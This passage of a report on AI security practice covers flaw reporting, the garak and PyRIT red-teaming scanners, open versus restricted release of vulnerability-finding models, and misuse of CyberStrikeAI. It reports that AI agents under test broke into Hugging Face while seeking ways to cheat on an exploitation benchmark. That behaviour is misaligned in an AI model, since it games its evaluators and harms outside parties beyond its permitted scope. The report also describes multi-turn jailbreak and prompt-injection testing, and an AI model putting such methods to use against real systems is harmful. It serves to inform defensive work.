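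McGregor and colleagues also suggest filtering reports by the sender's track record, as commercial bounty platforms do. This is hard to combine with anonymous reporting, which FLARE-AI allows, although a lasting pseudonym might allow both. Logging each test automatically can also help. At DEF CON, the software logged every prompt and answer, so people could not report a model's failures and hide its successes. FLARE-AI relies more on structured questions and automatic sorting, but a weak report could waste many recipients' time because one submission can go to all of them.

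Even careful reviewers may disagree about what counts as a flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that AI red teaming has no agreed scope or criteria for assessment. At DEF CON, whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the law and customs of the user's country. The panel tried to settle such disputes by comparing OLMo's behaviour with its documentation, and counted behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits as a flaw.

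This test is clear, but it gives developers a reason to promise less. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The organisers' broad description of the model had seemed to allow that use. The panel accepted the report and changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this change to make harm much less likely among responsible users, such as lawyers who might otherwise cite invented cases. They offer no evidence for that, and the change works only if people read the documentation.

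They suggest that developers list the uses they support and treat all others as unsupported, in addition to the usual practice of ruling out uses that prove unsafe. They also advise ruling out any use for which a developer lacks the experts to judge reports. FLARE-AI instead accepts reports of every kind of flaw and lets each recipient decide what to do with them. This loses fewer unusual reports but gives reviewers more to read. Its creators acknowledge that any definition of a flaw involves a judgement about how AI ought to behave.

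### A file of unfixed flaws

*FLARE-AI* acknowledges that a collection of reports about unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. Its system therefore doesn't store reports centrally, and the reporter decides who receives each one. This removes the most obvious target, but every recipient still has a copy, so an attacker could get a report sent to ten organisations by breaching the least secure one. The paper also describes ways for recipients to retrieve past reports and export them in bulk, which seems to require someone to store them after all.

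Stolen details of a flaw with no patch could stay useful for years, so the planned limits on access may matter more than where the reports are stored. Under FLARE-AI's design, developers would receive the full technical details, while incident databases would receive only what can be made public. The public could then learn from a database that a model leaks training data, without seeing the prompts that cause the leak. McGregor and colleagues also want a public database of flaws, modelled on the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, but they leave open what it should disclose and when. Secrecy could have offered only limited protection in the ChatGPT case, because the trick behind the leak was on Twitter weeks before OpenAI received the report.

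## Open-source tools for testing AI systems

A testing tool can put knowledge of a flaw into a program that anyone can run, whereas a report helps only the people who receive it and have time to act on it. The five-person company with the email assistant will probably never read the research on jailbreaks, but it can download a free scanner and try thousands of hostile prompts on its product. Two of the most widely used tools are garak, which NVIDIA maintains, and PyRIT, which Microsoft maintains.

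### How garak runs a test

Leon Derczynski, a researcher on language software, has held the copyright to the program garak since 2023 and first kept its code on a personal GitHub page. NVIDIA now hosts the code under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) compares the program to Nmap, which finds the computers on a network by sending out messages and studying the replies.

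The user first chooses a system to test, which can be a commercial model, a downloaded one or their company's own chatbot. Garak then runs its probes, each containing prompts aimed at one kind of failure. One probe contains requests for malware, and another contains instructions hidden in encoded text. A third checks whether a coding assistant recommends software packages that don't exist, because an attacker could register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. The user can also have garak paraphrase the prompts or alter them in other ways.

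Detectors then check the answers. Some search for particular words, such as a phrase that a jailbreak prompt instructs the model to use when it complies. Others are small models that recognise toxic text or false claims. The detector for invented software packages looks up each package name in a public repository. Because answers vary, garak collects ten per prompt by default, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

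The report consists of a full log of prompts, answers and verdicts, a shorter list of failures, and a summary page. Users can sort the summary by the OWASP Top 10 or by another list of risks, though Derczynski and colleagues warn that different lists produce different headline results. Users can also upload their findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public non-profit archive.

Most of the early probes used fixed prompts. One exception used a small model that read each answer and wrote the next message. It was trained on conversations that had led other models to produce toxic text. In *Garak*, Cankurt lists an attack spread over several messages and a probe for the tools that an AI agent can use, both added in the newer version 0.15.0.

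### How PyRIT differs

Microsoft's AI red team began PyRIT as a set of one-off scripts for its own work. Microsoft released it on 22 February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024), and the code has the open-source MIT licence. The team had used the tool in more than 100 operations by the time *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) described its design.

| Part of the test | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
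| System under test | Anything that returns text | A model, or another place the tester can send data, such as an inbox or a website |
| Test inputs | Probes, mostly with fixed prompts | Stored prompts and jailbreak templates, or a second model that writes new prompts |
| Changes to inputs | Paraphrasing and encoding | The same, plus translation, changes of tone, and conversion to images or speech |
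| Judge | Keyword searches and classifiers | Rules, classifiers or a language model that gives a verdict, a score or a category |
| Record | Full log, list of failures and summary page | Database of every conversation, which the tester can export |

PyRIT's most distinctive feature in 2024 was its ability to attack a model through conversation. The tester sets a goal, and an attacking model sends the target a message. A judging model then checks whether the attack has worked. If it hasn't, the attacking model uses the target's answer to generate another message, and the process repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried this on Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password at each of ten increasingly difficult levels. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four levels. Gandalf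 had no memory of earlier attempts, which made it an easier target than a system that detects repeated probing.

The email company can use Microsoft's PyRIT to put hidden instructions in a test email and have the judge check whether the assistant forwards the invoices. The 2024 version of garak covered what a model would write, but not weaknesses in the surrounding system, such as poor access controls. The two tools have since become more alike. PyRIT now includes a ready-made command-line scanner and a graphical interface, and garak has gained attacks on agents.

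Another open tool, Meta's CyberSecEval, checks whether a coding model writes insecure code. In one test, it shows the model the ten lines that came before a known mistake in a real program and checks whether the model repeats the mistake. Giskard, from a company of the same name, writes tests based on a description of the user's product. Promptfoo runs tests that a team defines in a configuration file, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which promotes a rival tool that takes instructions in plain language. *BlackIce* (2025) packages red-teaming tools in one ready-made environment, so a team doesn't have to install each one separately.

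### Reading a result

Suppose the email company makes 200 attempts against its assistant and the scanner marks five answers as failures. The measured failure rate is 2.5 percent. With only 200 attempts, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 5.7 percent.

That interval allows for chance but not for a detector that makes mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers, it will raise about four false alarms in 200 attempts, so four of the five failures could be errors. It may also miss real failures. The company can correct for both kinds of mistake if it knows how common they are:

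true failure rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

With a miss rate of one third, the true rate is 0.005/0.647, or about 0.8 percent, which is one or two real failures in 200 answers. With so few cases, reading the five flagged answers is better than trusting a formula. Somebody also has to read a sample of the answers that passed, because missed failures are among them.

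The interval also assumes that the 200 attempts were independent. If the scanner sent 20 prompts ten times each, all five failures might have come from one prompt. An attacker who used only that prompt would succeed about half the time, which the 2.5 percent average would hide.

Small samples also make it hard to rank models. When Derczynski and colleagues tested garak's attacking model, GPT-3.5 gave toxic answers 1.0 percent of the time and GPT-4 2.9 percent. With 20 conversations of five exchanges each, those rates amount to roughly one toxic answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, too small a difference to show that GPT-4 was worse.

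According to garak's *FAQ*, the scores have no scientific validity, and users can't meaningfully compare scores from different probes. To give users some context, garak compares each pass rate with those of a set of reference models:

Z = (pass rate − average pass rate of the reference models) / standard deviation of those rates

garak's *Calibration* page defines a Z above 1 as much better than average. Suppose the assistant passes 97.5 percent of one probe's attempts. If the reference models average 90 percent with a standard deviation of 5, its score is +1.5. If they average 99 percent with a standard deviation of 1, the same assistant gets −1.5. A high Z-score can also hide a serious problem when every model does badly.

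Even a perfect score on a test can be misleading. In an example on NVIDIA's page for garak, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to instructions in encoded text than an older, weaker model, which probably passed because it couldn't decode them.

### How well the scanners work

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman et al., 2024) compares garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval. The Fujitsu researchers ran about 5,000 hostile prompts against four models and judged more than 1,000 of the answers by hand to check the scanners' classifications.

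Garak had the widest coverage, with more than 20 pairs of attacks and detectors, against nine for Giskard. Its attacks also appeared the most effective, with success rates ranging from about 20 percent to nearly 70 percent depending on the category. But its detectors were the least reliable, with an error rate of up to 37 percent in detecting successful attacks. This casts some doubt on garak's success rates, because each scanner's rates were based on its own detection results. PyRIT's judge made the fewest errors.

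A plausible cause of the difference is that Garak relied mainly on matching words, and a model can refuse a request while repeating the words a detector is looking for. A language model that reads the whole answer can often recognize such a refusal, but it costs more to run and may judge the same answer differently the next time. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, notes that Microsoft's documentation warns of false positives and tells users to check results before acting on them.

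These error rates are out of date, because Fujitsu's team tested garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, and by September 2026 garak had reached 0.17 and PyRIT 1.1. Newer tests focus on agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) is a hands-on study of how well PyRIT supports attacks such as poisoning an agent's memory, misusing its tools or changing its goals.

A more accurate scanner doesn't necessarily make its users more secure. They still have to fix what it finds, and after a clean result they may launch a product they would otherwise have tested further. Fujitsu's comparison measured only the scanners, so it can't show whether their users became more secure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits PyRIT with moving Microsoft's red team from fully manual testing to work supported by automation. This evidence is closer to practice,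 but it comes from the tool's maker. Microsoft's red team also consists of experts who work with the people who can fix the products, so a small firm might benefit much less. A convincing study would give a scanner to some firms but not to other, similar ones, then test all of them with attacks that the scanner doesn't contain.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Six days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, some members had also recently signed an open letter about possible bans on open-weights models. The alliance was therefore partly a response to the attack and partly a campaign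 against regulation.

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) named 37 launch partners of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Hugging Face and the foundation itself, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects. A week later the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Meta had signed the open letter but was not a launch partner.

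The three companies' absence from the alliance matters less for testing than for incident reporting, since garak and PyRIT can both test commercial models over the internet. The alliance wants to collect incident reports through SAFE, its proposed exchange, and those companies see attacks on some of the most widely used models. They do share security work elsewhere, including in CoSAI.

Members announced their contributions in two batches. The first included NOOA, an NVIDIA framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. It also included Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for model weights, which prevents a downloaded model from running hidden code. The second, in NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, included garak, PyRIT and several newer projects. Microsoft's RAMPART turns red-team findings and incidents into tests that rerun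 whenever the software changes. Amazon's Cedar lets a company write strict rules for what an agent may do. Uber released parts of ADR, which reconstructs what an agent did and why. The company already uses ADR on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

RAMPART is particularly relevant to pooled information, because other teams can run a test of a past failure without studying the original incident. But the contributions as a whole are less impressive than the list suggests. PyRIT had already been public for more than two years, and garak for longer. Akamai, a network company, offered insights from its research, and SpaceXAI had promised to release the weights of its Grok models but had not yet done so. The alliance made existing tools easier to find, which has some value in such a crowded field, but not every new member contributed a new one.

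On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that it had taken over the alliance. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* describes the foundation as a neutral home where competitors can work on shared infrastructure. The move addresses, at least formally, the worry that NVIDIA would run the group in its own interest. NVIDIA still has a commercial reason to promote open models, because it sells the chips that companies need to run them themselves.

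### Whether open tools favour defenders

The alliance argues that defenders need tools they can study, change and run on their own computers. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* adds that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure, and asks governments to treat open tools as defensive assets. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face, whose staff used an open-weights model to investigate after closed models had refused to help. That example is more about access to powerful models than to scanners.

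The history of the scanners is better evidence for open testing tools. Fujitsu's researchers could examine garak's detectors because the code was public, and they released their labelled answers so that others could improve on them. Outsiders have also added attacks to PyRIT. A group at Stanford, for example, contributed the automatic jailbreak published in 2023. Version 1.0 of PyRIT includes some techniques from garak, so Microsoft's users gained from work on NVIDIA's project. A closed product might have been just as good, but its users would have had to trust the vendor's claims about its accuracy.

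Attackers can download the same programs, as the developers of both tools admit. Derczynski and colleagues write that garak may help malicious users at first, but they expect security to improve once people report what they find. They base this expectation on experience with ordinary software, which is a weaker guide to flaws that have no patch. Both tools also make attacks easier to carry out. Garak's developers want non-experts to be able to use it, and Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests that easy-to-use tools increase the number of capable attackers more than papers do.

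Defenders still have some advantages. The email company can run thousands of prompts against a test copy of its assistant, read its internal records and change its settings. An outsider who ran that many prompts against the live product would be easy to notice and might lose the account. Garak's developers ran into a similar obstacle when Cohere's service rejected so many of their toxic prompts that they couldn't complete the test. Attackers can avoid this problem by testing prompts privately on an open-weights model and then trying only the successful ones on the live product, because some attacks work on more than one model. Ready-made scans therefore probably help defenders more than attackers when the target is a closed service, but it is much less clear who benefits more when anyone can download the model.

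Developers can also train their models to pass known tests. Scores then keep rising while the tests represent less and less of what attackers now do, a problem Derczynski and colleagues call dataset rot. They admit that the conversations used to train their own attacking model were stale because developers had used the same conversations to make models safer. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* advises against relying on garak pass rates more than six months old.

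Training against old attacks protects users from people who reuse those attacks. But buyers may take a good score as proof of resistance to new attacks, a mistake that Nasr and colleagues exposed in published defences. A model that writes new attacks during the test stays useful longer than a list of prompts, but it makes two scans harder to compare because each system may have faced different attacks.

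### Upkeep and ownership

Without regular updates, a scanner soon tests only for old attacks, so maintenance matters even more than it does for most software. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told IT Brew that much open-source work depends on volunteers, and that attackers have slipped malicious code into shared projects. Large companies back Garak and PyRIT, which makes neglect less likely. Garak had three releases between May and September 2026, and NVIDIA has made a long-term commitment to contribute to it under the same licence.

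Active development also creates work for users. PyRIT 1.0, released on 24 July 2026, renamed several of its main parts and changed how it stores conversations. Teams that had built tests on earlier versions had to adapt them. A large company can assign an engineer to this, but a small one may stay on the old version and miss new attacks.

Dickson expects more projects to sign their code. Scanner developers could do more of this themselves. Microsoft published PyRIT 1.2.1 on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, without provenance information. That doesn't suggest anything is wrong with the files, but a tampered copy of a scanner would be unusually damaging because a security team may give the scanner the keys to its AI systems and store successful attacks in its database.

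Corporate backing can also influence what a project tests. Microsoft (2025) built PyRIT into a red-teaming service on Foundry, its platform for developing AI products, and NVIDIA uses garak in a product called NeMo Auditor. Garak also works with NVIDIA's guardrail software, so users can compare a model with and without the guardrails. These uses give both companies a reason to keep paying for maintenance, but also a reason to favour attacks that their own products handle well, or to keep the most convenient features for paying customers. Outsiders can check the public code for bias in the choice of attacks, but they can't see work that a company never releases.

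The alliance's move to the Linux Foundation only partly addresses this, because NVIDIA still hosts garak and Microsoft still hosts PyRIT. The licence is a stronger protection, because a company that lost interest or sold its project could not take back the versions already released, and anyone could continue from the last one under another name. A successor would still need people to follow new attacks and write tests for them. Garak had about 1,300 forks on GitHub and PyRIT about 900 in the autumn of 2026, but most forks are just copies, and few of their owners are likely to take on that work.

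## AI that finds software vulnerabilities, released openly or to a few

Garak and PyRIT look for flaws in AI systems. Makers of AI that looks for vulnerabilities in ordinary software also have to decide who may use it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, arranged for the finalists in a competition to release their systems as open source from August 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave only about 50 organisations access to a model.

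### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, teams had to build systems that could find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in the software, so they knew how many to expect. The scoring rewarded quick patches and accurate analysis of bug reports.

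Such a system first searches the code for vulnerabilities. Fuzzing, an older method, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. A language model can instead read the code and point to likely mistakes, including logic errors that cause no crash. Because models also report vulnerabilities that don't exist, the system then tries to confirm each suspected fault, ideally with an input that triggers it. Finally, a model writes a patch, and the system checks that the fault is gone and the program still works. Two of the three winning teams combined fuzzing with language models, while third-placed Theori relied mostly on models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

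DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the competition's final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, 37 percent were found and 25 percent patched. The final's totals count a vulnerability if any of the seven systems found it, so a single system would probably find fewer.

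The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. Maintainers had found and fixed one of the C vulnerabilities at about the same time. The teams supplied 11 patches for real vulnerabilities, all for Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems had done about equally well in both languages on the planted vulnerabilities, so the contest may have overstated how well they could repair real C code. With so few real cases, though, the difference could be due to chance.

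DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task could be a working demonstration of a vulnerability, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed at the same one. The seven teams spent about $359,000 on computing in the final, including $82,000 on language models, and together found 72 different vulnerabilities. That is roughly $5,000 per vulnerability, a better guide than $152 to the cost of finding a new one. It is still far less than the largest bug bounties, which run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

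### What became of the open systems

Four of the seven teams released their systems on 8 August 2025, and the others were to follow within weeks. DARPA and its partner agency for health research then offered another $1.4 million to teams that used their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the SQLite database, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They earned $830,000, or $10,000 per vulnerability.

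The work continued after the prizes ended. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, now has a team to host and develop the released systems for volunteer maintainers. Its *AIxCC Challenge Impact on Open Source Security* reports that one of these systems, FuzzingBrain, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects.

Infrastructure operators have been slower to use the systems. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, had more success with the US health department. It says their joint project has fixed many vulnerabilities in medical devices.

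The teams also had to change their systems after the contest, for example to produce reports people could read. A hospital that downloads the contest version still needs an engineer who can make such changes, and it may also need a commercial model. Theori's system mainly used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a free copy of its code could stop working as intended if either company restricted cybersecurity work. Users can try switching to an open-weights model, but the contest results don't show how well that would work.

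### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

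Anthropic restricted the model because it could find vulnerabilities and write working exploits for many of them with no human guidance. The company said no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Such safeguards are hard to design because a defender testing a vulnerability and an attacker preparing to use it may make the same request. Anthropic expected rivals to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix as many vulnerabilities as possible before then.

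The early finds included a vulnerability that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, even though its developers are careful. Another had been in the video program FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers patched both before Anthropic described them.

According to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Cloudflare had found 400 of these and 1,600 less severe bugs. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before.

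Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of them. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as severe as the model had estimated. From this Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and severe. That projection is too high if the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, because it assumes that the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones.

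Of the 530 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 (14 percent) had been patched. Across all severity levels, Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports, or 6 percent. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed some patches released without public notice. But some maintainers had also asked it to slow down, a problem that clearing houses now try to manage.

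### What outsiders could check

Anthropic withheld the details of unpatched vulnerabilities, as coordinated disclosure requires. For some of them, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short code computed from a text. In practice, nobody could find a different text that produces the same code. Once the details are public, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic already had them in April. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether the vulnerability is real or serious.

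In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that the company was in effect asking people to "trust us". He found it suspicious that so few of the vulnerabilities had patches, and called the claim that Mythos is better at finding them than other models "just not true". The complaint about secrecy is fair, because the figure of 10,000 comes from the partners and outsiders can't check it. The low patch rate is weaker grounds for suspicion, since most of the reports were still within the 90 days that Anthropic allows.

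The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. It says the jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 were among the largest it has seen. This counts against Schneier's view that there was nothing special about Mythos, although GPT-5.5's similar jump gives his view some support. AISI's tests use set exercises and simulated networks, so they can't confirm how many vulnerabilities Mythos found in real software.

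### Who gets access

A restricted release can protect people who never use the model. If Mozilla uses it to fix Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, and attackers gain no new tool. Anthropic used this reasoning when it added about 150 organisations, many of them suppliers of widely used software, to Project Glasswing on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

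The same announcement says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the June expansion, so at least 99.9 percent of those who would need such tools still lacked access. Fixes by large suppliers don't help with software that a small firm writes for itself, or with a volunteer-maintained package that no partner has examined. From the start, maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but Anthropic decided whom to admit.

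That gives a private company a lot of influence over who is well defended. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those that got it. OpenAI has a similar two-tier system and vets researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work.

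The Linux Foundation argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, citing Hugging Face, which relied on an open-weights model when it was attacked. But the supporters of open and restricted release overlap. IT Brew points out that the Linux Foundation, NVIDIA and CrowdStrike belong to both Glasswing and the Open Secure AI Alliance.

Anthropic later widened access. In August it offered defenders the cyber capabilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, through security companies, and set up a $35 million fund to give open-source developers free use, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to its most capable models and moved Glasswing's members into the highest.

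| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that do authorised attack testing | Red teaming and developing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Up to 25 |

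Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a volunteer maintainer can apply for Defense Access and should hear back in two days. Applicants need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, which excludes maintainers who want to stay pseudonymous. Anthropic also normally keeps data on how members use the models. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access, however experienced they are. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government, so a European grid operator that wants the model for its most sensitive tests needs the cooperation of a foreign company and a foreign government.

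### How long a head start lasts

Six months passed between the announcement of Glasswing and the launch of tiers that gave individuals access to Mythos models. The wait put people without access at risk if attackers could get a comparable model in about the same time. Attackers would most likely use an open-weights model, since they could remove its safeguards and no developer could monitor or ban them.

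AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that two leading open-weights models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks for particular skills and on a set of simulated networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

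On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On the long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. On the short tasks, the other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a model released five months earlier. On the long attack, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best at the time. DeepSeek's lag on the long attack was therefore more than seven months, which the headline range does not include.

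If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weights model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation. Its comparison covers closed models only up to February 2026, before the jump in April, and can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat that jump. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, though not necessarily with open weights.

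The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so they may be closer than they looked. On the other hand, its simulated networks had no defenders to notice an attack, and there were too few networks to measure the lag on long attacks precisely. CAISI (2026), the US government centre that tests AI models, gave a longer estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that figure covers five subject areas, not just cyber skills.

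A model's price may matter to attackers as much as its skill. At list prices, a full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal may choose a weaker model like DeepSeek V4-Pro because about 70 runs with it cost as much as one with Claude.

The value of the head start also depends on how fast defenders can fix vulnerabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they know of 100 on the first day and can write and install patches for 15 a month. After four months 40 are still open, and after seven months none are. Letting more people search would lengthen the list without speeding up the repairs, unless the newcomers also wrote and tested patches. Wider access therefore helps most when it goes to people who can fix the code, such as its maintainers.

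### Whether smaller models find the same vulnerabilities

A head start is worth less if attackers can already do the same work with the models they have. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this work doesn't need a frontier model. He works for AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities and so has an interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos.

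Fort isolated the code containing vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap models, most with open weights. All eight models he tried recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight explained it fully.

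Critics objected that picking out the right code for the models was the hardest part of the job. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a similar test by another code-security company. None of the models tested found the vulnerability when given the whole file, and none found it reliably when given only the right function. They found it reliably only when given a precise description of the flaw, which Semgrep believes AISLE had supplied to its models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the debate, also says that AISLE's models received detailed hints. Fort had acknowledged from the start that he was not testing whether the models could search a whole program on their own.

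Another weakness of the original test is that a model that calls everything vulnerable would have got a perfect score. A reader noticed that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after it had been fixed. In a follow-up, Fort gave six models both versions of the code, three times each. They flagged the vulnerable version all 18 times, but also flagged the corrected version 12 times out of 18.

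False alarms matter much more in a large program. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 functions are vulnerable. A scanner that finds all 10 but wrongly flags two thirds of the rest would produce about 6,660 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary code, which resembles vulnerable code less than corrected code does. But even a rate of 1 percent would mean about 100 false alarms for 10 real vulnerabilities. Only one model made no mistakes in Fort's follow-up, and because it had only three trials, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 63 percent.

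Fort answers that the system around the model should catch these errors, as the AIxCC systems do when they test a suspected vulnerability before reporting it. This argument is reasonable, and AISLE has results to support it. Fort says in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning, and that FreeBSD confirmed and published them. These findings show that another system could find vulnerabilities Mythos missed, but not that small open models were enough, since AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's.

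Finding a vulnerability is also different from exploiting it. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that neither AISLE's report nor a second attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results settles whether Mythos is better at building usable exploits. If it is, a restricted release denies attackers the skill they most want, while defenders without access can still do much of the searching with other models.

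### CyberStrikeAI

The AIxCC systems need a program's source code and produce patches for it. CyberStrikeAI was built to test live systems by attacking them. It lets an AI model direct more than 100 existing security tools, and its developer published it as open source on 8 November 2025. Companies use such tools to test their own networks, but the software cannot verify whether a user has permission to test a network.

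The best-documented misuse is a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which companies use to protect their networks. Amazon reported the campaign in early 2026 and shared the address of a server the attacker had used. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, found CyberStrikeAI running on that server and saw it contact the firewalls (*Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*). The Hacker News (2026) describes the attacker as a suspected Russian speaker.

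Team Cymru saw CyberStrikeAI on 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026. It expected attackers to use the tool more, but it connected only one of the 21 addresses to an attack, and some of the others may have belonged to legitimate testers. It also judged that the developer, who is based in China, had some ties to the Chinese government, citing an award from China's national vulnerability database and contact with a security firm that reportedly works for Chinese intelligence. This is weak evidence that the state had any part in the tool, and the known attacker was apparently not Chinese.

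ThreatBook, a security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in September 2026, according to ThreatBook's *News Releases*. On 26 November it withdrew the open version and removed the project from GitHub. ThreatBook said it did so because attackers around the world were increasingly using AI testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI. It now offers a closed edition with more features to enterprises whose identity it has verified. That reason fits what Team Cymru found, but the withdrawal also removed a free competitor to ThreatBook's own product.

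ThreatBook warned users that any copies appearing elsewhere might not be safe. The code had been public for more than a year, so an attacker who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Anthropic can cut off a user who breaks its rules because its model stays on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. ThreatBook has that kind of control only over the new edition. Withdrawing the old one mostly affects people who don't yet have a copy and legitimate testers who relied on updates.

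## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and the proposed incident exchange

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face although nobody had told them to attack it, unlike in the CyberStrikeAI attacks on firewalls, where the attacker chose the targets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software that OpenAI was using to test them. About ten days after OpenAI admitted this, Anthropic disclosed break-ins during its own tests.

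In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) so that companies could learn from one another's incidents. The exchange's potential benefit depends partly on who knew about the break-ins and when.

### Who knew what, and when

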